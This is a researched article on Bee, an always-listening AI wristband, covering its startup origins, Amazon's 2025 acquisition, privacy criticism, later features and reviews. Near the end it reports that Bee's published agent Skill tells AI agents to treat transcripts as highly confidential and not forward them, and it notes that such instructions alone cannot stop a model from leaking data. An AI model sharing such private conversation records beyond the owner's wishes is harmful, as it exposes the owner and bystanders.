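# Amazon's Bee wearables, from the 2025 acquisition to Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse

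## Bee before Amazon: the startup and its first wristband, 2022 to mid-2025

Bee is an AI service that keeps a written record of its user's day. A small device on the wrist or clothing picks up conversation, and the user's phone sends the audio to remote servers, where software turns it into text, summaries, reminders and suggested tasks. A San Francisco startup also called Bee (legally Bluush Inc.) built the service and sold the first device, a $49.99 wristband named Bee Pioneer. The basic design was already in place when Amazon agreed to buy the startup in July 2025. Amazon announced two more devices, Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse, in October 2026.

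### From a conversation to a to-do list

The Pioneer's microphones pick up both the wearer and the person they are talking to. The device sends the sound to the Bee app on the wearer's iPhone over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link that uses little power. Ethan Sutin, Bee's co-founder and chief technology officer, described the next steps in a podcast interview on 19 February 2025 (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 807 transcript*, 2025). A small neural network on the phone checks whether anybody is speaking. The phone sends the audio to Bee's cloud servers, where a speech-to-text model transcribes the conversation as it happens. Sutin said that Bee never stores the audio. The transcript is kept until the user deletes it.

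Accounts differ on where the transcription happened. Android Authority's *I tried a new AI wearable at CES 2025* (2025) put it on the phone. A month later, Sutin said it took place in the cloud, and Magid, in *Wearing a device that listens to everything you say and hear*, a column for the Mercury News, described the same path from device to phone to cloud. The confusion may come from a second version that Bee was testing but had not released when Sutin spoke, in which everything ran on the iPhone and worked even in airplane mode. That version needed five models: one to detect speech, one to transcribe it, one to tell voices apart, one to index the text for searching, and a language model to write the summaries. Sutin thought its summaries were surprisingly good and its assistant "a little rough".

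A raw transcript is not much use until the software has worked out who said what, a step called speaker labelling. New users train the app on their own voice, and the system converts each voice it picks up into a set of numbers that it can compare with the stored one. Users can also put names to other people's voices. Labelling mistakes do more damage than a misspelt word because every later step relies on the labels. TWiT's host, Leo Laporte, found on air that Bee had filed his wife's remark about coffee as a fact about him.

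The software also has to decide where one conversation ends and the next begins. In Latent Space's *Bee AI*, another podcast interview from February 2025, Sutin said this task hardly existed before, since nobody had needed to divide a whole day of speech. People change subjects without pausing, or pause in the middle of one, so Bee's software uses the subject matter as well as silences to separate conversations.

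Once the lunch appears to be over, it passes the transcript to a large language model, an AI system trained on text. The model writes a summary, picks out key points, describes the general tone and lists possible tasks. For example, "Send the budget by Friday" appears in the app as a suggestion, which the wearer can add to a to-do list or discard. At the end of the day, the app combines the conversations into a longer account of where the wearer went and what happened.

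Bee also tries to build up a set of facts about its user, which is harder because people change their minds and much of what they say soon stops being true. Sutin gave the example of "I'm going to London", which is true for only a week or two. A system that stores it as a permanent fact will give bad advice. In early 2025, Bee dealt with this by asking users to confirm or reject the app's guesses. The software then used the confirmed guesses to judge the doubtful ones.

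Bee also has to handle a large amount of text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sutin estimated his own output at 200,000 to 250,000 tokens a day, and he had accumulated about 50 million. That is far too many to give a model with every question, so the software has to find the relevant passages first. Bee tried the usual method, which turns passages into numbers and looks for those closest to the question, but found it inadequate. It built its own system, in which many small models search the record in parallel. The assistant could then answer a question about a trip to Taiwan, for example, by drawing on old conversations, email and the calendar, with a link to the conversation it had used.

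Sutin argued that all this was affordable for a $50 device because most of a person's day contains no speech, detecting speech costs almost nothing, and summaries do not need the best models. Bee ran some models itself and kept the expensive ones for harder jobs. Token prices were also falling fast.

### The founders and the date

Sutin had tried to build something like this before. In 2016 he started a company with Esther Crawford around a chatbot that asked people questions to build up a picture of them. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, did not yet exist, and the bot could not hold a convincing conversation. Sutin and his later co-founder recalled that some teenagers loved answering questions about themselves, but most people did not want to spend the time. Bee instead picks up facts from ordinary talk, with no typing, which looks like a direct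 response to that failure.

The company turned to video and became Squad, an app that let friends share their screens while they chatted. Maria de Lourdes Zollo, who was born in Caracas and grew up in Italy, joined after working with TikTok. Twitter bought Squad in 2020, according to Cowboy Ventures, one of its investors. Zollo and Sutin moved to Twitter and worked on Spaces, its live audio rooms, where Sutin helped with the speech-to-text software for captions. They left before Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022. Zollo became chief executive of Bee.

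Bee was founded in 2022. Preqin's *Bee AI*, a company profile from a financial data firm, gives that year, and the founders' account supports it. Sutin told Latent Space that they began work again "right before ChatGPT came out", which was in November 2022. Agent Community, a website about AI agents, gives 2024, probably because Bee became visible to outsiders when it raised its first reported money in July of that year.

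Bee raised $7 million in a seed round, the first substantial investment in a young company. Exor, the holding company of Italy's Agnelli family, led the round. FinSMEs' *Bee Raises $7M in Seed Funding* (2024) listed the other investors as Greycroft, New Wave, Banana Capital and Brian Bedol. It described a device with a microphone, about the size of an AirTag (Apple's coin-shaped tracking tag), due in autumn 2024.

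The product changed considerably before it went on sale. The first hardware had a camera, but the founders dropped it because sending images wirelessly all day would have needed too large a battery, a wrist camera captures little of interest, and pictures would have made the privacy problem worse. They also tried a pendant. Zollo said users, particularly women, disliked it because it got in the way of other necklaces, and users asked for a bracelet instead. An earlier version ran for about 35 hours on a charge, but Zollo found that people much preferred a device that could go a week without charging. Bee had its first circuit boards made in Los Angeles, where defence suppliers work quickly but charge high prices, and then moved assembly to Taiwan.

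### A phone for the AI

The founders wanted Bee to take notes and also carry out the tasks it noticed. Software can easily act inside a service that has an API, an official channel through which other programs can send it instructions. Gmail has one, so Bee's assistant could send an email. But many phone apps have no public API, which made it harder for Bee to act in them.

Sutin got around this by giving the AI its own phone. For each user who joined the trial, Bee ran a "cloud phone", a software imitation of an Android phone on a remote server, with the user's apps and access to their accounts. It ran Android even if the user owned an iPhone. The AI operated the apps through their screens, as a person would. In principle, this let it use any app without the developer's cooperation.

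Zollo and Sutin demonstrated it on Latent Space. Zollo sent Sutin a WhatsApp message asking for an Italian restaurant. Bee's software was checking Sutin's incoming notifications to see whether each was important enough to bother him with and whether the AI could act on it. Zollo's message met both criteria, so the app offered to find a place. Sutin agreed, and the cloud phone searched for restaurants, opened WhatsApp and sent Zollo a recommendation. TechRadar's *I can't decide if I love or hate this always-listening AI assistant* (2025) described a similar use, with the wearer speaking an instruction into the device.

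The founders had also let their two assistants negotiate where to have dinner. Using both people's tastes, locations and calendars, the software chose a nearby French restaurant that neither had visited, and they went. In a less successful test, Zollo, who likes candles, received a batch of them from Amazon, about twenty by her count.

The story is funny, but it also shows why mistakes matter more in this half of the plan than in the first. A bad action can spend money or message a friend before the user finds out, whereas a bad summary only wastes a minute of reading. Sutin seems to have taken this risk seriously. Users had to request the feature, Bee switched it on account by account, and he expected people to approve actions, at least at the start. Harper (2025), in *CES 2025 Shows off the Future of Wearable AI Personal Assistants*, found Bee's existing features "quite solid" and its promises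 to order groceries and send emails more doubtful. That was a fair reading in January 2025, because a demonstration run by the people who built the system is weak evidence that strangers could rely on it.

### The Pioneer, and why it was not an app

Bee presented the Pioneer in January 2025 at CES, the consumer electronics show in Las Vegas. The founders booked meetings with journalists and partners instead of taking a booth, because they thought a good one could cost a six-figure sum and would be easy to overlook anyway.

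The device they showed was about the size and shape of a fitness tracker but had no screen or health sensors. It had two microphones and one button, and the working part popped out of its silicone strap and fitted into a clip. On its product page, Bee claimed more than 160 hours of battery life, or about a week, but one of the Latent Space hosts, who wore a Bee every day, had been charging his every three days. A short press of the button muted the microphones, a double press triggered an action the user had chosen, and holding it down let the user talk to the assistant. A green light showed that the device was capturing speech. It stopped by itself after a period of silence, which the user could set from five minutes to 24 hours.

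Bee told Android Authority that it used a language model of its own along with models from OpenAI and Google. Sutin later said the outside suppliers had agreed not to keep customers' data or train on it. The app worked only on iPhones at first, and an Android test version followed in February. Bee shipped only within the United States.

Phones already have microphones, but Android Authority reported that Bee used a separate device because listening all day would drain the battery of a phone or smartwatch. Bee's hardware does the listening and leaves the rest to the phone.

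That is true, but the founders gave a fuller and more convincing answer a month later. They had tried an app first. Constant listening ties up a phone's microphone, every incoming call interrupts it, and the user has to remember to start it again. Bee also had a free Apple Watch version, which the team had managed to run in the background without draining the battery too badly, but it was interrupted in the same way. Apple also gave developers little control over the watch's microphone, so they could not set its sensitivity or sampling rate, which matter in a noisy restaurant. Zollo said that people often tried the watch app for a couple of days and then bought the wristband because they were tired of switching the app back on.

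If this is right, the Pioneer existed largely because of rules in Apple's software, which Apple could change. The founders more or less accepted this. They hoped for better results on Wear OS, Google's software for watches, and Android Authority concluded that future users might not need the wristband. Sutin described the hardware as "the ears of the AI", and Bee had little reason to make it expensive.

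### What owners paid

The Pioneer cost $49.99, and early buyers paid nothing more. Several published accounts suggest otherwise. In its article on the Amazon deal, the technology site nextpit reported that the companion app required a subscription of $19 a month, a figure that has persisted.

Almost certainly nobody ever paid that. The founders planned a subscription from the beginning, but at a different price and for a different purpose. Zollo told TWiT in February 2025 that Bee would soon introduce a $12 monthly subscription. Transcripts and basic memory features would stay free, and the fee would cover connections to services such as Gmail and Google Calendar, as well as agents that act for the user. Bee was then offering those connections for free. Smithsonian magazine's *The Eight Coolest Inventions From the 2025 Consumer Electronics Show* (2025) had listed the $12 charge in January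 as if it already applied. Harper, writing within days of the show, found no subscription fee, and Magid also reported that the service cost nothing, with a subscription planned for later.

Bee almost certainly did not start charging $19 in the spring, between those interviews and Amazon's purchase. One version of its product page advertises a Black Friday discount and mentions an Android app on the Play Store. The Android app appeared only in February 2025, so the sale cannot be earlier than November of that year, months after the nextpit report. On that page, Bee still promises a premium subscription "in the future", with details to follow. The paid plan, Bee Pro, arrived under Amazon's ownership. *Your personal wearable AI*, the front page of Bee's later website, links email and calendar connections to that plan, which is close to what Zollo had outlined.

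### After Humane and Rabbit

The low price makes more sense given that two AI gadgets had drawn enormous attention in 2024 but disappointed. The Humane AI Pin was a chest-worn badge with a camera, a speaker and a small laser that projected text onto the wearer's palm. The Rabbit R1, which debuted at CES 2024, was a handheld assistant. Harper judged that neither was as smart or as helpful as its maker had advertised, and Android Authority's writer walked into Bee's demo suite expecting a similar fiasco.

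Humane is the better documented case. Its pin cost $699, plus $24 a month for the service and a mobile data plan, according to GZERO Media. The first year came to $987, about twenty times the price of a Pioneer. One early reviewer's pin overheated and shut down during a photo shoot. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, puts Humane's orders at 10,000, against a goal of 100,000. HP bought the company for $116 million in February 2025 and, according to Fortune (2026), discontinued the product.

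Sutin owned a Humane pin and admired some of its engineering, but he thought it solved the wrong problem. Humane and Rabbit had tried to create a new kind of device to accompany or replace the phone, while he expected the phone to dominate for perhaps another five years. The pin was heavy, it ran hot, and its owner had to manage spare batteries. Its projector also required people to learn hand gestures for things they could already do on a phone's very good screen. Sutin said that people who had to hold out a hand anyway would rather use their phones.

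Bee reversed most of those choices. It left the screen, the mobile connection and the heavy computing to other machines, so it could sell a device for $50 that ran for days. It also kept its launch quiet, because the founders did not want to repeat Rabbit's big promises. Disappointed buyers had spent only $50, and they could still get summaries and reminders even if the cloud phone did not work.

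Bee's hardware and sales pitch were much more restrained than its aims. An AI that follows its owner's whole life and operates any app on the owner's behalf is at least as ambitious as anything Humane attempted, but Bee did not make the first sale depend on it.

It is hard to say whether that approach would have supported an independent company. In February 2025 Sutin said Bee was shipping more than 100 devices a day. At $49.99 each, 100 devices a day is about $5,000 in daily sales before manufacturing costs, and each new owner added to Bee's computing costs without paying a monthly fee. Sutin said the biggest markets were Texas and Florida. Many buyers were professionals who talk for a living, and others were students with attention disorders. People recovering from strokes or brain injuries also wrote in to say the record helped them, a use Bee had neither planned nor advertised.

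## Amazon buys Bee, July 2025

On 22 July 2025, Maria de Lourdes Zollo announced on LinkedIn that Bee was joining Amazon, and the startup posted a notice on its website thanking its customers. Amazon confirmed the news to TechCrunch. An Amazon spokesperson told Retail Dive by email that the companies had signed the deal but not closed it. Amazon did not disclose the price. It had offered jobs to all of Bee's employees but would not say how many there were.

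Bee was still a separate company the week Zollo announced the deal, although 9to5Mac pointed out that the post read as though the deal was finished, and eWEEK reported that Amazon had "quietly acquired" the startup. Anything Amazon said in July about Bee's data was therefore about what it would do later.

### When the deal closed

Neither company seems to have announced a closing date. The best evidence is a conference talk, *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence for an Always-On Personal Agent*, in which Bee engineer Steve Korshakov (2026) said that Amazon had acquired the company "about eight months ago". The conference ran from 29 June to 2 July 2026, according to AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, which suggests that the deal closed around the end of October or the start of November 2025.

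Bee also issued a new privacy notice on 2 September 2025, but that probably wasn't the closing date. If it were, Korshakov would have been speaking ten months after the deal closed, and companies revise these notices for many reasons, including to prepare for a sale. The deal had certainly closed by the end of the year. An article on Amazon's website in early January 2026 described Bee as having joined "last year", and in its preview of that month's CES show Amazon (2026) called Bee the newest addition to its devices business. The deal most likely closed in autumn 2025, though this estimate could be somewhat off because Korshakov was speaking loosely.

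### What Amazon got

Bee was a very small company, with between two and ten employees listed on LinkedIn, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon Is Acquiring Bee, an AI Wearable Startup*. Amazon also acquired an existing product, though Bee's website said that high demand had used up its stock and that shipments would resume in September. This is limited evidence of popularity, since a tiny company can sell out of a small production run. ETCentric's *Amazon Buying Startup Bee, Maker of the Pioneer AI Bracelet* cites a Bloomberg report that Bee had raised a total of about $8.5 million, slightly more than its 2024 seed round.

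The third thing was access to conversations outside the home. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, runs mainly on the company's Echo speakers, and TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* described it as having "mostly been stuck inside the house". If somebody agrees over lunch to bring a cake on Saturday, the Echo in their kitchen can't pick that up, but a Pioneer on their wrist can add the cake to a list of suggested tasks. Amazon was then rolling out Alexa+, a version of Alexa rebuilt on generative AI, and an assistant meant to act for its owner is more useful if it has a record of what the owner has promised to do. This seems to be the most plausible reason for the purchase, although GeekWire found it unclear at the time how Amazon would fit Bee into its other products. Bee did not connect to Alexa+ until October 2026.

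In July, Retail Dive offered another explanation for the deal, which was subscriptions. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has long favoured them, and they brought in $11.7 billion in the company's most recent quarter. But Bee's subscription revenue would have been too small to explain the purchase, at least in the short term. If Bee had kept selling 100 devices a day for a year, and every buyer had paid the $12 a month that Zollo planned to charge, subscriptions would have brought in about $5 million a year.

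The Wall Street Journal raised the possibility of using Bee's data to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Moves Into AI Wearables With Bee Deal*. Records of ordinary talk would be valuable for training and are hard to get elsewhere. But no public evidence shows that Amazon bought Bee for this purpose, and Bee had few users to supply such data.

Amazon declined to tell the Journal why it was buying the company. In her LinkedIn post, Zollo wrote that Amazon would help bring "truly personal, agentic AI to even more customers" (agentic software takes actions as well as answering questions). She also thanked Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, for championing Bee's vision, which suggests that the deal had senior support in that unit.

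Both companies said more about the deal in January 2026. Bee's article on Amazon's website said the team had "never imagined we'd end up at Amazon" but had come to think that its plans needed a partner with scale and expertise. That need fits the startup's position before the sale, when it had customers only in the United States and no subscription income. The article also described Bee and Alexa as natural complements. Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo, mostly praised Bee's team. MacDailyNews' *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026) quotes him calling Zollo and her team "incredible inventors" and asking the public to "stay tuned."

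### Ring, Eero and Halo

Amazon had bought makers of small devices before. Oreskovic (2025), in *Amazon goes shopping for an AI wearable*, grouped Bee with Ring, which makes video doorbells, and Eero, which makes home Wi-Fi systems from several linked routers. Amazon paid about $839 million for Ring in April 2018, according to its annual report. It bought Eero early the next year for $97 million, according to confidential documents cited by Mashable. Both companies kept their names and went on selling their own products, which Amazon connected to Alexa.

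Amazon bought Bee at a much earlier stage than Ring, which was already a well-known brand with a familiar product, the doorbell. Bee had been selling its first device for only a few months, in a category where the best-known product had just failed. Amazon almost certainly paid far less for Bee than for Ring, and probably less than for Eero, though a startup's size doesn't reliably predict its price in this market. Two months earlier, OpenAI had agreed to pay a reported $6.4 billion for a hardware company that was founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive and had not released a product.

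As a product, the Pioneer has more in common with Halo, a health wristband that Amazon developed itself and launched in August 2020. Halo had no screen. It tracked movement, heart rate and sleep, and its app estimated body fat from photographs that wearers took of themselves in underwear or tight clothes. The band also had two microphones, and if the wearer switched on a feature called Tone, it sampled their speech through the day and rated how positive and energetic they sounded to other people. The band cost $99.99, and membership cost $3.99 a month after a free trial.

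Five years before it agreed to buy Bee, Amazon was already selling Halo, a wristband that listened to its owner talk. Halo collected less than Bee does. It measured the sound of a voice without keeping a record of the words, and Amazon said the phone analysed the speech samples and then deleted them without sending them to the cloud. Even so, reviewers at the Washington Post called the band the most invasive technology they had tested.

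In April 2023 Amazon said it would end support for Halo that July. According to ETCentric, CNBC attributed the decision to a broader cost-cutting review. Amazon was cutting about 27,000 jobs at the time. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025) says Halo had also made little impression on a market full of fitness trackers. Amazon did not mention privacy as a reason, and weak sales during a round of cuts are enough to explain the decision.

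When Amazon shut down Halo, it refunded purchases from the previous twelve months, but the bands and their app stopped working on 1 August 2023, including for people who had owned one since 2020. This matters to Bee buyers because a Pioneer depends at least as heavily on its maker's servers. Ring and Eero are more encouraging precedents because Amazon has kept both going for years. Three cases do not establish much of a pattern, though, and Ring and Eero make products that many households already wanted.

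### The reaction, and the record behind it

Most of the coverage that week was about privacy. Engadget's *Amazon is acquiring an AI wearable that listens to everything you do* anticipated objections from privacy advocates, and Security Boulevard's *Amazon AI Privacy Panic* (2025) collected the complaints. TechRadar's columnist disliked the idea of muttered remarks becoming searchable notes, and pointed out that a mute button helps only people who know in advance that they are about to say something private. Oreskovic asked how the device would comply with state laws that require everyone in a conversation to agree to a recording.

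Readers of the technology forum Slashdot disagreed about whether Bee raised any new issues, given that Amazon already had microphones in millions of homes. In the comments under *Amazon Buys Bee AI Wearable That Listens To Everything You Say* (2025), one reader said that Echo speakers raised all the same issues. Another replied that an Echo does not follow its owner around recording what other people say.

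The second reader had the stronger case. Amazon designs Alexa devices to start recording only after they hear a wake word, such as "Alexa". An Echo is therefore not supposed to record a family argument, but a Pioneer is, even though some of the people arguing may never have heard of Bee. However, Bee was more cautious about keeping audio. It said it kept only text, while Amazon kept Alexa's voice recordings unless customers chose otherwise.

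Critics also cited Amazon's past conduct. Engadget recalled the 2019 discovery that Amazon employees were listening to Alexa recordings, including some the devices had made by accident. Bloomberg had reported that thousands of workers around the world did this to improve the software. Amazon said they heard only a tiny sample, and it later let customers opt out. SiliconANGLE brought up Ring, which had given customers' footage to the police without the owners' consent. Amazon told a US senator in 2022 that it had done so 11 times that year, in what it judged to be emergencies.

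The most serious items on Amazon's record are two cases that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, announced on 31 May 2023. Amazon settled both and denied breaking the law, so no court ruled on the allegations.

| | Alexa | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Main allegations | Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. When parents asked it to delete them, it failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. | Ring let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and its weak security let hackers take over accounts and cameras. |
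| Payment | $25 million civil penalty | $5.8 million for customer refunds |
| Other terms | Delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings and location data | Delete videos it had reviewed unlawfully, along with any algorithms derived from them, and set up a privacy and security programme |

In the worst Ring episode, an employee spent several months in 2017 watching thousands of videos from female customers' cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. That was before Amazon bought the company, so it is unfair to attribute it to Amazon, but the account takeovers continued under Amazon's ownership. The two payments together came to roughly half an hour of Amazon's 2022 revenue, so the money alone is unlikely to have changed the company's behaviour. Having to delete algorithms may have been a stronger deterrent.

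The Alexa case is the closer match for Bee. Part of the FTC's complaint was that Amazon deleted children's voice recordings but kept the transcripts. Bee also deletes audio and keeps transcripts, by design, and tells its users so. The assurance people heard most often in July 2025, that Bee did not store audio, therefore did not address what most needed protecting, which was the words. A transcript of a conversation with a doctor reveals nearly everything the recording would, and a computer can search it much faster.

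### What Amazon promised

Amazon answered questions about privacy that week in friendly, general terms. Spokesperson Alexandra Miller told The Verge, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that the company "cares deeply" about privacy and would work with Bee to give users "even greater control" once the deal closed. She added that Amazon had never been in the business of selling customers' personal information. Amazon also said that the way it designs products to protect privacy "would of course apply to Bee".

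The remark about selling data did not address the main worry, which was what Amazon itself might do with the transcripts. SiliconANGLE noted that Amazon also had not committed to Bee's policy of never storing audio. Amazon had not adopted Bee's unfinished plans either. The startup had talked about recording only people who had consented and letting users set topics and places where the device would stop listening, and it hoped to do more of the processing on the user's own hardware. In July, people outside the two companies could not tell whether Amazon would keep the audio policy or carry out any of these plans.

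Bee's existing customers had some written protection for conversations Bee had already transcribed. Under Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026), customer data acquired with a business stays subject to the promises in the old privacy notice unless the customer agrees otherwise. Later conversations have much less protection because they can fall under whatever notice is then in force. Bee's September 2025 notice allowed the company to collect voice patterns, health data and location, and to share data with affiliates and outside AI services, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare*. By November 2026, the privacy page on Bee's website showed Amazon's general notice.

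Amazon made firmer commitments after the deal closed. The January 2026 article said that Bee never stores audio, which answered SiliconANGLE's question. It also said that nobody except the customer could read the transcripts and summaries, "not even Amazon or Bee", unless the customer chose to share them.

Bee ran on Amazon's cloud servers before the sale, so its users' transcripts were already on Amazon's machines in July 2025. As an outside customer, Bee had Amazon's guarantee that Amazon could not look at the data. Korshakov said in his talk that this guarantee was no longer enough once Bee was part of Amazon, and that his team had to guard against people inside its own company. To do so, the team built a new encryption system.

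## The Pioneer under Amazon: new features and what tests found

Amazon kept selling the same $49.99 wristband after the deal, so Pioneer owners mostly saw changes in the app. The Bee team that made those changes had eight people when it joined Amazon, according to a January 2026 Bloomberg report carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star. Bloomberg gave no newer headcount.

Bloomberg dated the move to September 2025, a month or two earlier than Korshakov's remark implied. The earlier date fits that of Bee's new privacy notice, so September is probably the better guess for when the deal closed.

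### Four features, three of them finished

Bee's founders had always wanted the software to carry out tasks as well as take notes, and Actions is the part of that plan that reached ordinary customers. Bee already turned remarks such as "I'll send the contract tonight" and "Let's go through it on Thursday at ten" into suggested tasks. If the user connects Gmail and a calendar to the app, Actions can also write the email and create the calendar invitation. Zollo told Bloomberg at CES that Bee could now "basically follow up the conversations".

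Actions does much less than the founders had demonstrated a year earlier, when their software operated a whole Android phone in the cloud. It works only with email and the calendar, so it can't book a restaurant over WhatsApp. The narrower version was probably the right one to release, because a user can check a draft email for mistakes in ten seconds. However, Amazon said that Bee can "handle it for you" and didn't explain how much the user has to approve first.

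Daily Insights looks for patterns across weeks or months of conversations, email, calendar entries and health readings from HealthKit, the system that iPhone apps use to share health data. Amazon gave the example of commitments that people make on Mondays and have dropped by Friday. The software might respond to such a pattern by suggesting a goal. The feature also tracks the user's mood and "shifts in your relationships".

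It is the most ambitious of the new features and the hardest to check. Few people could say with confidence whether they have been more curt with their sister since March, and the feature's answer is even less reliable if some of the curt remarks it counted came from a television drama. Amazon, which sells the device, reported that customers find the feature like having a coach.

Voice Notes is far simpler. The wearer presses the button, says something, and finds it later in the app. Someone walking the dog can record a reminder that the car insurance runs out on Friday without stopping. The software does not have to identify the speaker or detect where a conversation ends, which are two of the hardest problems in the rest of the system. Voice Notes also lets people record thoughts they would never say to anybody else.

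Templates would adapt the format of a summary to the occasion. A student would get a lecture summarized as a study plan, and a salesperson would get a client meeting summarized as a list of next steps. Amazon included Templates in its January list of updates that Bee had already shipped, but described it in the future tense, so it had probably not been released yet.

In the same article, Amazon exaggerated by claiming that Bee needs "no setup, no training, no manual input". On its product page, Bee tells new owners to pair the device, choose their languages and train the app to recognise their voice. Testers also found that keeping the record accurate took regular work.

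On the same product page, Bee still listed the startup's promised limits on topics and places as a future feature. It also said that only trusted partners and early testers were trying its on-device models.

### Still an iPhone product

Bee does not seem to have fully supported Android by September 2026. It released a test version of its Android app in February 2025, and its product page still called the app an "early access build" in October 2026. Owners could use it for summaries, suggested to-dos and the chat assistant, but Bee said it was "not actively being supported right now". The page also advertised a Black Friday sale, so parts of it may have been nearly a year old.

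Other evidence supports this, though. By June 2026, Bee's command-line tool, which lets owners access their data from a computer, linked to an Android app, according to *@beeai/cli*, a page on the software package tracking site Pkg Stats. But Bee told people who wanted to use the tool that they needed the iPhone app.

### Taking the record out of the app

The user controls the command-line tool by typing short commands into a text window. *Your AI, your memory*, the front page of Bee's developer documentation, shows the basic ones. The command `bee today` brings up a briefing on the day ahead, and `bee now` lists conversations from the last few hours. To copy conversations, facts and to-dos to their computer, the user types `bee sync`, which saves them as markdown, or plain text with simple formatting marks. The user can limit the copy to recent days or to one kind of data.

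Another command, `bee stream`, sends out events as they happen, including each new remark labeled by speaker, according to Bee's instructions. A programmer could use it to switch on a lamp whenever someone in a meeting says "deadline". To use any of these features, the owner has to unlock a hidden Developer Mode by tapping the app's version number five times.

Outsiders had built something similar before Amazon was involved. In October 2024, before the Pioneer appeared at CES, go-go-golems published *Bee.Computer SDK CLI*, a free tool that let users manage their conversations, facts and to-dos through Bee's own programming interface. Amazon therefore inherited a fairly open product, and under Amazon, Bee kept it open and added to it.

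If Amazon closed Bee, as it did Halo, an owner who had run `bee sync` occasionally would at least keep the exported text.

Bee's command-line tool can also connect Bee to other companies' AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets an assistant request data from other programs and send them instructions. The tool can act as an MCP server, the program that answers the assistant's requests. *MCP*, a page of the same documentation, gave one-line commands for linking the tool to Anthropic's assistant Claude and to two coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

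If an owner asks Claude what the plumber said about the boiler, Claude starts the Bee program on the owner's computer, and the program signs in with its stored login. Claude then searches through the program for exact words or for passages with a similar meaning, and can limit the search to a certain period. The program returns the matching conversations. Claude requests the transcript of the most likely one and answers from it.

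Bee's server offers 34 operations of this kind. Twenty-five only read data, including transcripts, voice notes, insights, photos, recent visits and the owner's current location. The other nine let the assistant add, change or delete facts and to-dos, mark to-dos as finished, and accept or dismiss Bee's suggestions. None of the 34 lets it delete or rewrite a conversation, which limits the damage from an assistant's mistakes, though it could still delete a fact wrongly.

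Bee says this arrangement keeps the data on the user's machine, which is only partly true. The link between the two programs does stay there. Bee also offers a second kind of connection that works like a small web server and accepts requests only from the same computer and only with a secret code of at least 32 characters. But Claude and Codex normally run their language models on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so when Claude reads the plumber's conversation, the text normally goes to Anthropic's servers.

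Bee also publishes a Skill, a packaged set of instructions for AI agents. In it, Bee asks agents to treat everything they read as "highly confidential" and not to forward it beyond what the owner wants. This is sensible, but the instructions alone can't prevent a language model from sharing the data.

For now these are tools for enthusiasts. A public directory that first listed the Skill in February 2026 counted 205 installs, and Pkg Stats showed 900 downloads of the command-line tool. Most owners therefore probably depend on the accuracy of the app's own summaries.

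### A month of fact-checking

The most detailed public test of a Pioneer took place before Amazon agreed to buy Bee. Victoria Song wore one for a month in early 2025 for the technology site The Verge. Digitpatrox's *Bee review* is a full copy of her article.

Song took the device to a demonstration of a machine that prints foundation make-up. The app produced a good summary that included the main points, a make-up artist's compliment about her skin, and the prices, which she had already forgotten. But it got the product's name completely wrong, which is one of the most important details in notes from a product demonstration. New brand names are hard for speech-to-text software because it has seldom encountered them.

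The app's account of the rest of that day was less accurate. Song had some video meetings, talked to a colleague, met a friend for dinner and took a bus home. According to the app, she had discussed a patient of hers in Louisiana who was harming somebody, and had driven somewhere with a friend, reminiscing about childhood, while the car made a "rocky sound".

Song is a journalist and has no patients, but she thought another passenger might have been talking about one. The car was actually the bus, and the transcript of the dinner contained no childhood memories. Based on the first two mistakes, Bee's software then suggested that she check on the patient urgently and look at the car. One of the five tasks it suggested that day was useful.

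This shows how errors build up in a system with several stages. The microphones worked properly and picked up the noise on a bus. The software treated that noise and the strangers' talk as part of Song's own conversations. The language model, which is good at producing fluent text, then turned the fragments into a smooth story, so nothing looked doubtful about the suggestions that reached the to-do list.

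Television and music caused the same trouble. The app turned the lyrics of a Kendrick Lamar song into an acquaintance named Kendra Montesha, who liked mustard and turning off televisions. After Song watched an episode of *Abbott Elementary*, a comedy about teachers in Philadelphia, the app advised her to follow news of a transport strike for the sake of her students. Zollo told her that Bee was working on "liveness detection", an update to distinguish broadcasts from real conversations. In the meantime, Song wore headphones or muted the device.

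The software also had trouble telling Song, her friend and the waiter apart at dinner. Song could correct this by labelling the speakers herself, but she soon tired of it.

Song's headline described the results as fanfiction, but her more serious complaint was that she began to doubt her own memory. The app had recorded her dislike of a German sausage, although she believed she had muted the device for the whole evening when she mentioned it. Several times she was sure that a "fact" had come only from her text messages, then found that she had mentioned it in passing and forgotten. Bee's record was right often enough that she couldn't ignore it and had to check everything.

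Song also found transcripts of a private conversation that a photographer had while taking pictures of the device, which she thought she had disconnected. This happened more than once. The Pioneer has no off switch, only a button that Song found fiddly.

Even so, Song called Bee "technically the most successful AI wearable" she had tried, and she liked it for work meetings. Her test covered far more of daily life than meetings, which is fair because Bee sells the device for all-day wear. *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You*, Al-Sibai's article for Futurism, describes the same errors from Song's test and doesn't report a separate one.

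### Did it get better?

Larry Magid, who also tested a Pioneer before the sale, had a better experience. Over several weeks, he found that most of the facts the app had gathered about him were correct, including his birth date and the medicines he takes, but some were wrong. One Sunday's summary reminded him of almost everything he had done. The software mistook television dialogue for his conversations a few times, and Sutin told him that a fix was close.

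Song and Magid ran into the television problem independently. Their verdicts may differ partly because Song compared the app's account with her own diary and went back to the transcripts, while Magid gave a general impression. Readers can easily miss an invented detail when a summary gets the outline of the day right.

Reviews from Amazon's first year with Bee are more favourable but less informative. Corey Quinn, a self-described sceptic about Amazon's AI products, called the device "distressingly, upsettingly good" in his 2026 column *Skeptic's hands-on review*. His praise carries some weight because he did not expect to like the device, but it isn't a count of errors. In May 2026 the Bee app averaged 4.7 out of 5 from about 2,100 ratings in Apple's App Store. Those ratings come from people who chose to install an app that records their conversations, and many who disliked the idea would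 never have tried it.

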